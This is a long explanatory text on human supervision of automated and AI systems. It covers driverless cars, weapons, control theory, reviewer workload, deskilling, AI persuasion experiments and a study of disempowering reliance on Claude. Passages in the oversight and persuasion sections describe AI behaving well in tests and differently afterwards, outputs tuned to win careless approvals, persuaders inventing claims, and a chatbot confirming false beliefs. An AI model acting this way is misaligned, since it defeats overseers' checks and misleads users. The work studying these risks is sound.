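People also disagree about which drivers to compare the cars with. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was significantly higher than that of New York's existing taxis and other hired cars. Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, says this is wrong. Even if it is, the group's comparison is reasonable, because a robotaxi that replaces a professional driver may prevent fewer crashes than one that replaces an average driver, who is sometimes drunk or half asleep. We also can't tell from Waymo's figures whether people behave differently around its cars, as the drivers did in the experiment where automatic steering stopped them from learning to take turns.

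### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a chatbot rarely hurts anyone, but cutting the power to a two-legged robot can make it fall over, and a car that stops in a tunnel or at a junction becomes an obstacle. Engineers therefore design a safe stop as a separate manoeuvre. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if no assistant responds to one of Aurora's driverless lorries, the lorry should do something like pull safely off the freeway. Waymo designs its cars to find a place to pull over if they lose a stable connection.

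During the power cut, many cars stopped in the road instead of driving on or pulling over. Smith argues that this affects how regulators should classify them. Under a widely used scale of driving automation, a Level 4 vehicle drives itself within set conditions and needs no human to take over, while a Level 3 vehicle may ask a person to take over. Smith thinks a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3.

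Pulling over can also cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Someone at the wheel would probably then have got out to look, but the car began its routine for pulling over after a collision and dragged her about six metres. The routine was meant to clear the road, but it was unsafe because the software hadn't detected that she was under the car.

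### People who never agreed to take part

A company can restore last week's software on a car, but that doesn't heal an injury or recover the 40 minutes a patient lost in an ambulance.

Driverless taxis can also affect people who never chose to use them, such as pedestrians crossing the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Smith says that fire crews and police officers who deal with stalled cars are in effect subsidising the companies that run them.

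Defenders of driverless cars can reply that pedestrians never agreed to face tired or drunk drivers either, and that a 93 per cent fall in pedestrian injuries lowers their risk. This is a strong argument if the figure holds, but lower risk doesn't give pedestrians a say. KQED reports that state agencies have most of the power to regulate Waymo, so San Francisco officials can question the company but have little authority to restrict it.

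### One update, thousands of cars

An update to a fleet spreads both improvements and faults to every vehicle, just as an update to a shared model spreads them to all of a bank's branches. Suppose an update adds an error that occurs on average once every 100,000 miles. Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week in early 2026, so the error would occur about 40 times in the first week. The company could try the update on 1 per cent of its cars first. They would drive about 40,000 miles in a week, and there would be about a 67 per cent chance that the error didn't appear. A longer trial would be more likely to reveal it, but any faults that the update repairs would remain in the other cars for longer. Simulations can cover many more miles, but they will reveal the error only if engineers have thought to include the situation that triggers it.

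Expansion brings more such situations. By August 2026 Waymo was operating or preparing to operate in 15 American cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that its cars keep encountering events for which they have no set response. A growing fleet can have more incidents even if each mile becomes safer. If the distance driven doubles and the rate of incidents per mile falls by a third, the number of incidents still rises by a third.

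### Weapons that select targets

Some weapons also choose what to hit. Israel's Harpy, a drone developed around 1990, can circle over an area and dive at a radar whose signal matches its program, without a person approving the target. People choose the area, time and kinds of radar beforehand, so they can't respond to changes after launch unless they can still communicate with the weapon. Because enemies can jam the radio link, armies have a reason to build weapons that don't need it. Defensive systems leave people very little time to decide even when the link works. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. A soldier had approved the shot, which is why people debating these weapons call for "meaningful" human control rather than just a person who presses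 the button.

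## What human supervision requires and how well people do it

A supervisor needs all five of the following: a response that fits the problem, information that arrives in time, the power to intervene, the competence to judge that information, and a reason to act on it. The Patriot crew who shot down the British jet were in the loop and could have held their fire, but they had no good way to find out within about a minute that the battery had misclassified the aircraft.

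### Enough responses to match the system

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), worked out how many responses a controller needs. His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), compares the number of different disturbances a system can face, $D$, with the number of different responses its controller has, $R$. If the same response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome, the number of different outcomes, $O$, has a lower limit:

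$$O \ge \frac{D}{R}$$

Suppose the agents that answer Ana's customers can go wrong in six ways, such as paying a refund twice or quoting someone else's order, and each fault needs its own remedy. If Gita's screen has only two remedies, at least three different outcomes remain possible, and she can correct at most two of the six faults, however hard she works.

A stop button avoids this limit because it produces the same outcome for all six faults, but no customer then receives a reply. Ana can also reduce what the agents can do. If she withdraws their access to the bank account, the faults involving refunds disappear and Gita needs fewer remedies. This also has a drawback, since people buy general-purpose agents largely for the variety of things they can do.

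Ashby's law sets only a minimum requirement for control, because people can have the right response available and still not choose it. The Patriot crew had a suitable response for a missile and another for a friendly jet, but they chose the wrong one.

### Finding the weak part of a control circuit

Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find where control could fail. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it from the idea that accidents happen when a system's controls don't keep it within safe limits. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to systems that contain AI.

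Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or system states, that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who can send commands to what and which information comes back. Next they ask how each command could be unsafe, and finally they look for the causes.

Gita's command to stop the agents could be unsafe in four ways. She might fail to give it when the agents are paying refunds twice, or give it when nothing is wrong and keep customers waiting. She might also give it an hour late, or restart the agents before anyone has repaired the fault. Barrett and colleagues expect problems of timing and duration to be especially hard to overcome because AI systems can act much faster than people.

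The causes may lie in any part of the circuit:

| Part | In Ana's company | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Gita and the rules she follows | She doesn't stop the agents because nobody else could answer 200 letters a day |
| Actuator | The stop command | It halts new letters but not refunds already in the queue |
| Controlled process | The agents | An update changes how they handle complaints |
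| Sensor | The log | It contains the agents' own summaries, which omit failed payments |

Gita also relies on her understanding of how the agents behave, which STPA calls a process model. It may be out of date after an update. If she overestimates the agents, she will give them letters they can't handle, and if she underestimates them, her safeguards may be too weak. Barrett and colleagues include the possibility that an AI system behaves well during testing and differently afterwards. Its supervisor's tests would then have confirmed a false process model.

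STPA can also reveal accidents in which every part works as intended. Suppose Gita holds doubtful letters until Monday so that she can read them properly. Ana has promised a refund to anyone who waits more than two days for an answer, and a program pays these refunds automatically. The program then pays the customers whose claims looked most doubtful, because Gita held their letters.

Controls can also weaken gradually. An organisation that has had no accidents may conclude that its precautions are unnecessary, although it may only have been lucky. Leveson therefore recommends regular audits, and a check on the controls whenever the system changes.

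Barrett and colleagues analyse only one simple arrangement, in which people control a single process that contains AI. They leave out interactions between several agents, and don't claim that their method finds every hazard or would work for systems far more capable than people. They demonstrate it on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses AI to monitor chats. The demonstration shows that analysts can use the method, but not that it prevents accidents.

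### Control by reasons

A control circuit can work well and still keep a system to an aim nobody should have set. People debating autonomous weapons were calling for "meaningful human control" before anyone had defined it in detail. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for it, called tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour would change when the relevant facts, or the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon that distinguishes soldiers from farmers could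 have a perfect record in trials and fail in the same way.

Engineers usually study how a controller's commands affect a machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with tracking, which concerns whether the machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons. Those reasons may be a designer's or a lawmaker's, so a driverless car that slows down near schools could meet the tracking condition even if nobody is watching it. Someone who can switch a system off may have no meaningful control if she can't tell when to do so. A system under meaningful control can also serve bad ends, because the people whose reasons it tracks may be wrong.

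Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for it. That responsibility may come from an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. A pilot may have no time to overrule a collision-avoidance system, but he had a duty to check the system before relying on it. If its designers made a proper check impossible, responsibility may trace back to them.

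To meet this condition, a company must do more than name a supervisor. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that a driver in that position also needs suitable training and a car that makes it practical to take over.

### When reasons don't settle the choice

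Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to show which option is best. In an example he takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and for most people it wouldn't. It is therefore unclear what a careers program would have to recommend to track that person's reasons.

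One proposal is that systems should respond only to good reasons, rather than to whatever motivates the user. A car would then not drive over a neighbour's flower bed for a user who wanted revenge. Kozlovski doubts that it should also refuse to take a gambler to a casino where he plans to lose his child's college fund. Designers could instead set moral boundaries in advance, perhaps by keeping the car off lawns but not letting it judge destinations. Neither solution helps with the choice of career, because both options have good reasons behind them and fall within any sensible boundary.

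Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest ranking reasons by how close they are to the immediate action. In their example, Lucy wants to drive her automated car herself, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control because her broader aim of getting home safely outranks her wish to drive. The car could resolve any conflict if every reason had a numerical score, but the choice between law and music gives us grounds to doubt that all reasons fit on one scale.

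The objection weakens the idea of meaningful control less than it first appears to. Whether to avoid an obstruction is a clear decision, and so are many of the decisions that people most want to control. When the reasons don't settle a choice, the system can return it to the person whose life it affects. However, the system would have to recognise such cases, and answering each question takes some of the supervisor's time.

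### Ten hours of review every hour

Suppose a company runs 20 agents, each of which takes 60 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review an action. Reviewing everything takes

$$20 \times 60 \times 30 = 36{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or 10 hours of work for every hour the agents run. The company would need ten reviewers who never took a break. One reviewer can check 120 of the 1,200 actions, or a tenth.

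If 1 per cent of the actions are harmful, there are 12 harmful actions an hour. A reviewer who checks a random tenth of all actions sees 1.2 of them on average. If she recognises 80 per cent of those, she catches about 8 per cent of all harmful actions. If she recognised every one she saw, she would still catch only 10 per cent on average.

A filter that picks out suspicious actions can make a much larger difference. If the tenth of actions it selects contains 75 per cent of the harmful ones, the same reviewer catches 0.75 × 0.8 = 60 per cent of all harmful actions. The table also assumes that she wrongly stops 5 per cent of the harmless actions she reviews.

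| Average per hour | Random tenth | Filtered tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions she sees | 1.2 | 9 |
| Harmful actions she stops | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 11.0 | 4.8 |
| Harmless actions she stops | 5.9 | 5.6 |

With the random sample, a harmful action comes up about once every 50 minutes, and about six in seven of her interventions are mistakes. Colleagues whose work she delays will soon complain, which gives her a reason to approve more. With the filter, more than half of her interventions are correct.

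The supervisor still needs to check some of the actions that the filter doesn't send her. Three of these an hour are harmful, and if they are all of one kind, she may not know that kind exists. If she spends part of her time checking a random sample of the actions she isn't sent, she can estimate how many harmful ones the filter misses.

These figures are based on the assumption that each action is harmful or harmless by itself and is carried out only after the supervisor has decided on it. Anthropic's data on Claude Code showed that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users do, so many actions are carried out without a separate decision.

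### What reviewers miss

The reviewer's 80 per cent success rate is also an assumption. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. They are also more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own.

Researchers can measure how well people catch an AI system's mistakes by planting errors. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) asked people to check figures for companies' emissions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, including four types of mistake that real language models had made in earlier work, so they knew the correct answer in every case and could tell which kinds of error each reviewer missed.

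An agent's work is harder to check than a single figure, because an error may lie anywhere in a long sequence of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of how people check such sequences. In the first, participants used a detailed display of the agent's steps and summaries but missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then tried three other designs and found that focusing on the steps gave people useful context but could also make them feel justified in relying too much on the agent. Finally, they built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and were more confident, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

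Ana could use the new interface to get through more reviews in a day, which would be a gain. But if she judged it by her staff's confidence, she would wrongly conclude that it had improved their decisions.

Supervision can also allow approval by default. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) is about website designs that manipulate visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. The researchers found that agents were vulnerable to these designs, then had each participant complete eight tasks alone and supervise OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. Supervisors watched a playback of the agent's actions, and letting it continue counted as approval. Many real systems work the same way, and no one can tell from their records whether a supervisor agreed or had stopped paying attention.

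In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed more than 300 results from over 100 experiments and found that people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI system, the combination outperformed both, but when the system was better, adding a person made the results worse.

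For example, a system might get 90 cases out of 100 right, while a person alone would get 80 right. If she overrules the system 15 times, correcting five of its mistakes but changing ten of its right answers to wrong ones, together they get 85 right. That is better than she would do alone but worse than the system would, because she can't tell well enough when to overrule it.

It can still make sense for people to supervise a system that outperforms them. Most of these experiments measure average performance on a task, whereas a supervisor may need to prevent one rare disaster. If one of the five mistakes she corrected would have emptied the company's bank account, preventing that loss could justify ten spoiled answers about delivery dates.

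### Skills that fade without practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate the parts of a job they can, then expect the operator to monitor the equipment and take over when it fails. But the more reliable the equipment is, the less the operator does the work herself and the more out of practice she gets. The failures that require her to take over also tend to be unusual ones that call for more skill than routine work.

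Some of the best recent evidence on this problem comes from colonoscopies. Doctors performing them look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies performed in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those performed in the three months after, using only procedures done without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

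That is a fall of about a fifth, and a missed adenoma can harm a patient. But the researchers didn't assign doctors or patients to the two periods at random, so the patients may have differed, or something else may have changed at the centres. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. The researchers also stressed the limits of an observational study, according to Scimex.

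A Norwegian trial reached a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers withdrew it. They measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before.

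Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary. Those doctors were still using AI for some procedures when they performed the others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on AI, since it made no measurable difference to them while they had it.

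The Norwegian trial can't rule out a loss of skill either. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall to about 23 per cent, close to the Polish result. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. All seven had also gained up to two years of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a decline.

Learning with AI might even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but it covered only six doctors. So the evidence is mixed, and it concerns people who use AI to do their own work. Someone who only approves an agent's work gets less practice than these doctors did.

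### Whether supervising wears down the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current AI agents make effective supervision harder, and that supervising them makes people worse at it.

Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal while checking the agent's plan, its choice of tools and the possible consequences of each step. The agent can produce this material faster than she can read it, and it repeatedly prompts her for permission to continue. She may develop approval fatigue, meaning she stops paying close attention to what she approves. She also starts using shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

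They also describe a feedback loop in which a developer counts approvals as evidence of success and trains the next version on them. The training may favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make it easier for a tired supervisor to approve without thinking. The next set of approvals is then even less informative. Users' ratings can reinforce flattery in a chatbot in the same way.

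The argument is plausible. There is good evidence that people accept wrong answers from machines, but the evidence for lasting damage is weaker. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite measurements of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they call this evidence initial. Much of their evidence also concerns using AI rather than supervising it. Gita might forget how to write a good letter because the agents write them all, yet get better at noticing the agents' typical mistakes. Nobody has yet shown the full feedback loop operating in a working product.

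Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, one of which is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a web page is much easier than authorising steps in a plan that is still unfolding, and that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. The comparison with search engines does seem weak, but adaptation could still solve part of the problem, because the Norwegian doctors' results suggest that some losses may be small or temporary.

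Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records would help supervisors, but dispute the view that these would be enough. They point out that an explanation can be wrong and can make people trust a system more than they should. Better software also can't give a supervisor expertise she lacks or relieve her fatigue after hours of approvals. The interface that made people faster and more confident but no more accurate supports their argument.

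The third view is that supervision will become unnecessary once developers have aligned AI systems with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that no one has demonstrated such systems, and that developers who train on users' preferences need those preferences to reflect careful judgement. The second point is stronger because it applies even if alignment eventually succeeds. Until then, careless approvals would slow developers' progress, since they would be using those approvals to improve their systems.

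Proposed changes to supervision involve both developers and employers. Software could prompt a supervisor to record her own view before it shows the agent's recommendation, and could group related actions so she can judge them together. Employers could schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and make sure nobody supervises an agent whose output they personally profit from. People may dislike some of these measures, especially those that slow them down.

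### Deciding before the agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, want to move much of the supervisor's work to before and after the agent acts. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automatic equipment into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. They favor this shift because monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up for long, and constant monitoring of an agent defeats the purpose of having one.

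In one example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles her correspondence. Over a week it declines many meeting requests, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice, and she considers teaching them one of her main duties. She could have reviewed every refusal and approved them all, because the problem is visible only when the refusals are viewed together.

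Baum and colleagues suggest that she write a "normative agenda" stating the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must return a decision to her. She might write that students take priority over journalists, and that the agent must ask her before it declines a third student in one week. She would then inspect the results and revise the agenda. This is one way to meet the tracking condition, because the agent would respond to her long-term commitments as well as to the current request.

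The agenda also saves her time. If each review takes 30 seconds and the agent returns only two of the 40 messages it sorts each hour, she spends one minute an hour on reviews instead of 20. But she has to know her own priorities well enough to write them down, and the agent has to follow them. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda with no way to enforce it is only a statement of intent. They also warn that writing the rules can give someone an illusion of control.

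In their view, she must answer for what the agent does even when she isn't at fault, because she could have taken precautions. That seems fair for someone who chose the agent and wrote its rules, but it would be much less fair for an employee whose company chose the agent and won't let her change its settings.

### Where a supervisor adds something

Supervision is most useful when the supervisor can notice things the system can't. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a group of AI agents to study a material with X-rays. One agent, called Team Lead, coordinated the others. The researchers recorded who introduced each error and who caught it.

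Team Lead introduced the most errors and caught many of its own. Errors that the person caught in someone else's work made up 18 per cent of all corrections in the first experiment, 8 per cent in the second and 18 per cent in the third. Team Lead's shares were 18, 25 and 22 per cent.

The person and the agents tended to notice different things. Agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The person once saw that the measurements had shifted towards one of the material's structures and away from another, which led two of the agents to find and correct a bias in the group's data collection. Between 59 and 68 per cent of corrections involved more than one participant.

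These are only three experiments, and the people in them were working on a scientific problem with the agents, which probably kept them more alert than a queue of approvals would have. But the results fit Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that combinations of people and AI work best when the person has the stronger judgement. Being stronger at one part of the task can be enough. In the X-ray experiments, the person only had to be better at recognising a physically odd result.

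A supervisor also needs to know what her job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most participants began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. This is thorough, but it saves no work and would be impossible with a system that takes 1,200 actions an hour. Some participants found better approaches, such as checking mainly the tests with zero or full marks, where they expected the system to do worse.

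Supervisors' incentives also matter. If Ana judges Gita by how many letters go out, holding one back counts against Gita even when she is right to do it. Mitchell and colleagues, following work by Sterz and colleagues, argue that a supervisor must be competent, must want to do the job well and must be rewarded for doing so. Ana could instead give Gita credit for the faults she finds, but Gita might then start finding faults that aren't there.

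Ana can test how well the arrangement works. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that itself needs testing, because workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, among an agent's real output. If Ana plants 20 faulty letters and Gita catches 16, the best estimate of her detection rate is 80 per cent. With so few letters, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent, so Ana would need to repeat the test. She would also have to keep the planted letters from reaching customers.

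## What happens to people's own choices

Ana can plant faulty letters to find out how many Gita catches, because she knows which letters are wrong. Testing whether people still make their own choices when an AI system picks their news or writes to their families is harder, because nobody has a list of correct answers. People have long relied on maps, lawyers and friends without losing their personal autonomy, meaning their ability to act on their own aims. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of reliance and influence reduce it.

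### Three accounts of personal autonomy

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argues that people act of their own free will when they act on desires they want to act on. He describes a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants to be free of that desire. When the addict takes the drug, he acts on a desire he rejects, so he is not acting of his own free will.

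Critics asked why the second desire should count as the addict's own. If it has to be backed by a third desire, the third needs a fourth, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered that a person can commit decisively to a motive, and later that it is enough to be satisfied with it, without restlessness or resistance. This ends the series, but people can also be satisfied with a motive because someone has manipulated them.

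The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls accounts of autonomy "content-neutral" or "procedural" if they set no limits on what an autonomous person may value. Under such an account, someone could autonomously decide to obey a chatbot in everything. *Autonomy, ethical* (Reath 1998) contrasts this with the view that autonomy requires being able to revise one's values in the light of objective or fully reasonable ones. That view could rule out total obedience, but someone would then have to say which values are reasonable, and few people would want an AI developer to do it.

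Joseph Raz adds that people need worthwhile options to be autonomous. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he imagines a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to live on. The man can decide when to eat and sleep but nothing more important, so Raz doesn't consider his life autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) instead treats autonomy as self-government, which doesn't guarantee a wider range of options. On that view, the man may still govern himself but lacks opportunity.

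Relational accounts of autonomy start from people's ties to one another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, "relational" can mean simply that autonomy doesn't require self-sufficiency, or that history, race and class shape who people are. Baumann's *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes causal from constitutive accounts. On a causal account, a domineering husband may damage his wife's ability to make up her own mind. On a constitutive account, living under his authority is itself a loss of autonomy, even if that ability is undamaged.

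### A route, a message and the news

Finn follows a navigation app to a customer's warehouse. He wants to arrive by two o'clock and doesn't care which streets he takes, so he would endorse nearly every turn, and he can ignore the app if he likes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which someone loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains GPS. The paper doesn't count this as disempowering, because people can see the world accurately and act on their values without that skill. But if Ana starts to discipline drivers who leave the suggested route, Finn loses some autonomy on both Raz's account and a relational one, because he can no longer refuse the directions, even though they are the same as before.

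Cara has quarrelled with her sister and asks an assistant to write an apology. She likes the draft and sends it. On Frankfurt's later account she acted autonomously, because she felt no resistance. The next morning she rereads the message and thinks she would never have said it. Anyone who defends an endorsement account then has to explain which reaction counts. Raz would see little wrong, since Cara could have edited the draft or telephoned. On a relational account, it also matters how the apology affects her sister, who may forgive Cara only because she believes Cara wrote it herself.

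Ben lets an agent pick six articles for him every morning, and he is happy with them. Millions of other articles are available, but he can't choose them or object to their omission if he doesn't know they exist. After a year, the agent may also have partly shaped what satisfies him, just as a video feed's predictions change what its users watch. His endorsement is therefore weaker evidence of autonomy than Finn's. It would count for more if he could see how the agent chooses, change its instructions, and sometimes read a newspaper the agent hasn't filtered.

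### How well AI systems persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

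The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

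| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their results improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

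The AI systems were probably more persuasive than the coached debaters because they supplied so much more material. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI systems lost their lead when the researchers limited them to human length and speed. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up.

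In the fourth experiment, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects didn't last. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither still had a detectable effect on donations. A campaign that reached voters the day before an election could benefit from the larger initial effect, but it would first have to get them to talk for 15 minutes, which these participants were paid to do. The experiments also don't show that AI would be more persuasive than a friend, or than anyone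 speaking face to face.

### When a changed mind is still one's own

A shift of 13 points in opinion doesn't show that anyone lost autonomy. Suppose Hal opposes a new bypass until an AI system gives him three accurate facts about traffic near the school. He checks them and changes his mind, for reasons he accepts. If the system had invented the facts and he hadn't checked them, a survey could record the same shift. But he would probably drop his new opinion once he learned how he came to hold it. To separate the two cases, researchers could tell people which claims were false and then ask for their opinions again.

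The same kind of system can make people's beliefs better or worse. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and a 2026 study in which language models could also persuade people to adopt such theories. They also cite Luettgau and colleagues' finding that talking to an AI system increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet, which makes it a useful alternative for people who find searching difficult. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots, people's own estimates improved after they worked with an accurate algorithm.

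These results are about knowledge and judgement, but AI can also widen the range of things a person can do, which matters most on Raz's account. Suppose Ines reads only Portuguese, so she can apply for only three of the 40 training courses in her town. With a translation program she can consider all 40. Much of that gain disappears if she asks an assistant for advice and it mentions only three. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with richer ones, but their experiments didn't test this.

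### Reliance in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for harmful reliance in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This definition is close to an endorsement account that also requires accurate beliefs. It doesn't count all deference as harmful, since people sensibly defer to doctors.

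It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone values, so the researchers measured the potential for harm. Claude models screened and rated the conversations. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them. This risk appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases in which people handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude were rarer. But at a rate of 0.076 per cent, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

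The potential for harm varied widely by subject. It was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some people asked the chatbot for a complete romantic message, sent it, and came back for the next one. Others regretted sending theirs, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent of all conversations, and signs that someone had adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

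These rates are rough. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a "moderate" case rated as "severe" would count as agreement. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Chatbots other than Claude may give different results.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was below average where people had acted in ways they came to regret. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but relying on them may encourage harm that goes unnoticed.

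Developers often train a separate model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 prompts designed to invite harmful reliance. Selecting the answers it scored highest barely changed how common disempowering answers were. That is a better result than raw approval ratings would suggest, but training a chatbot on this model's scores still wouldn't reliably correct the problem.

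### Flattery without a change of mind

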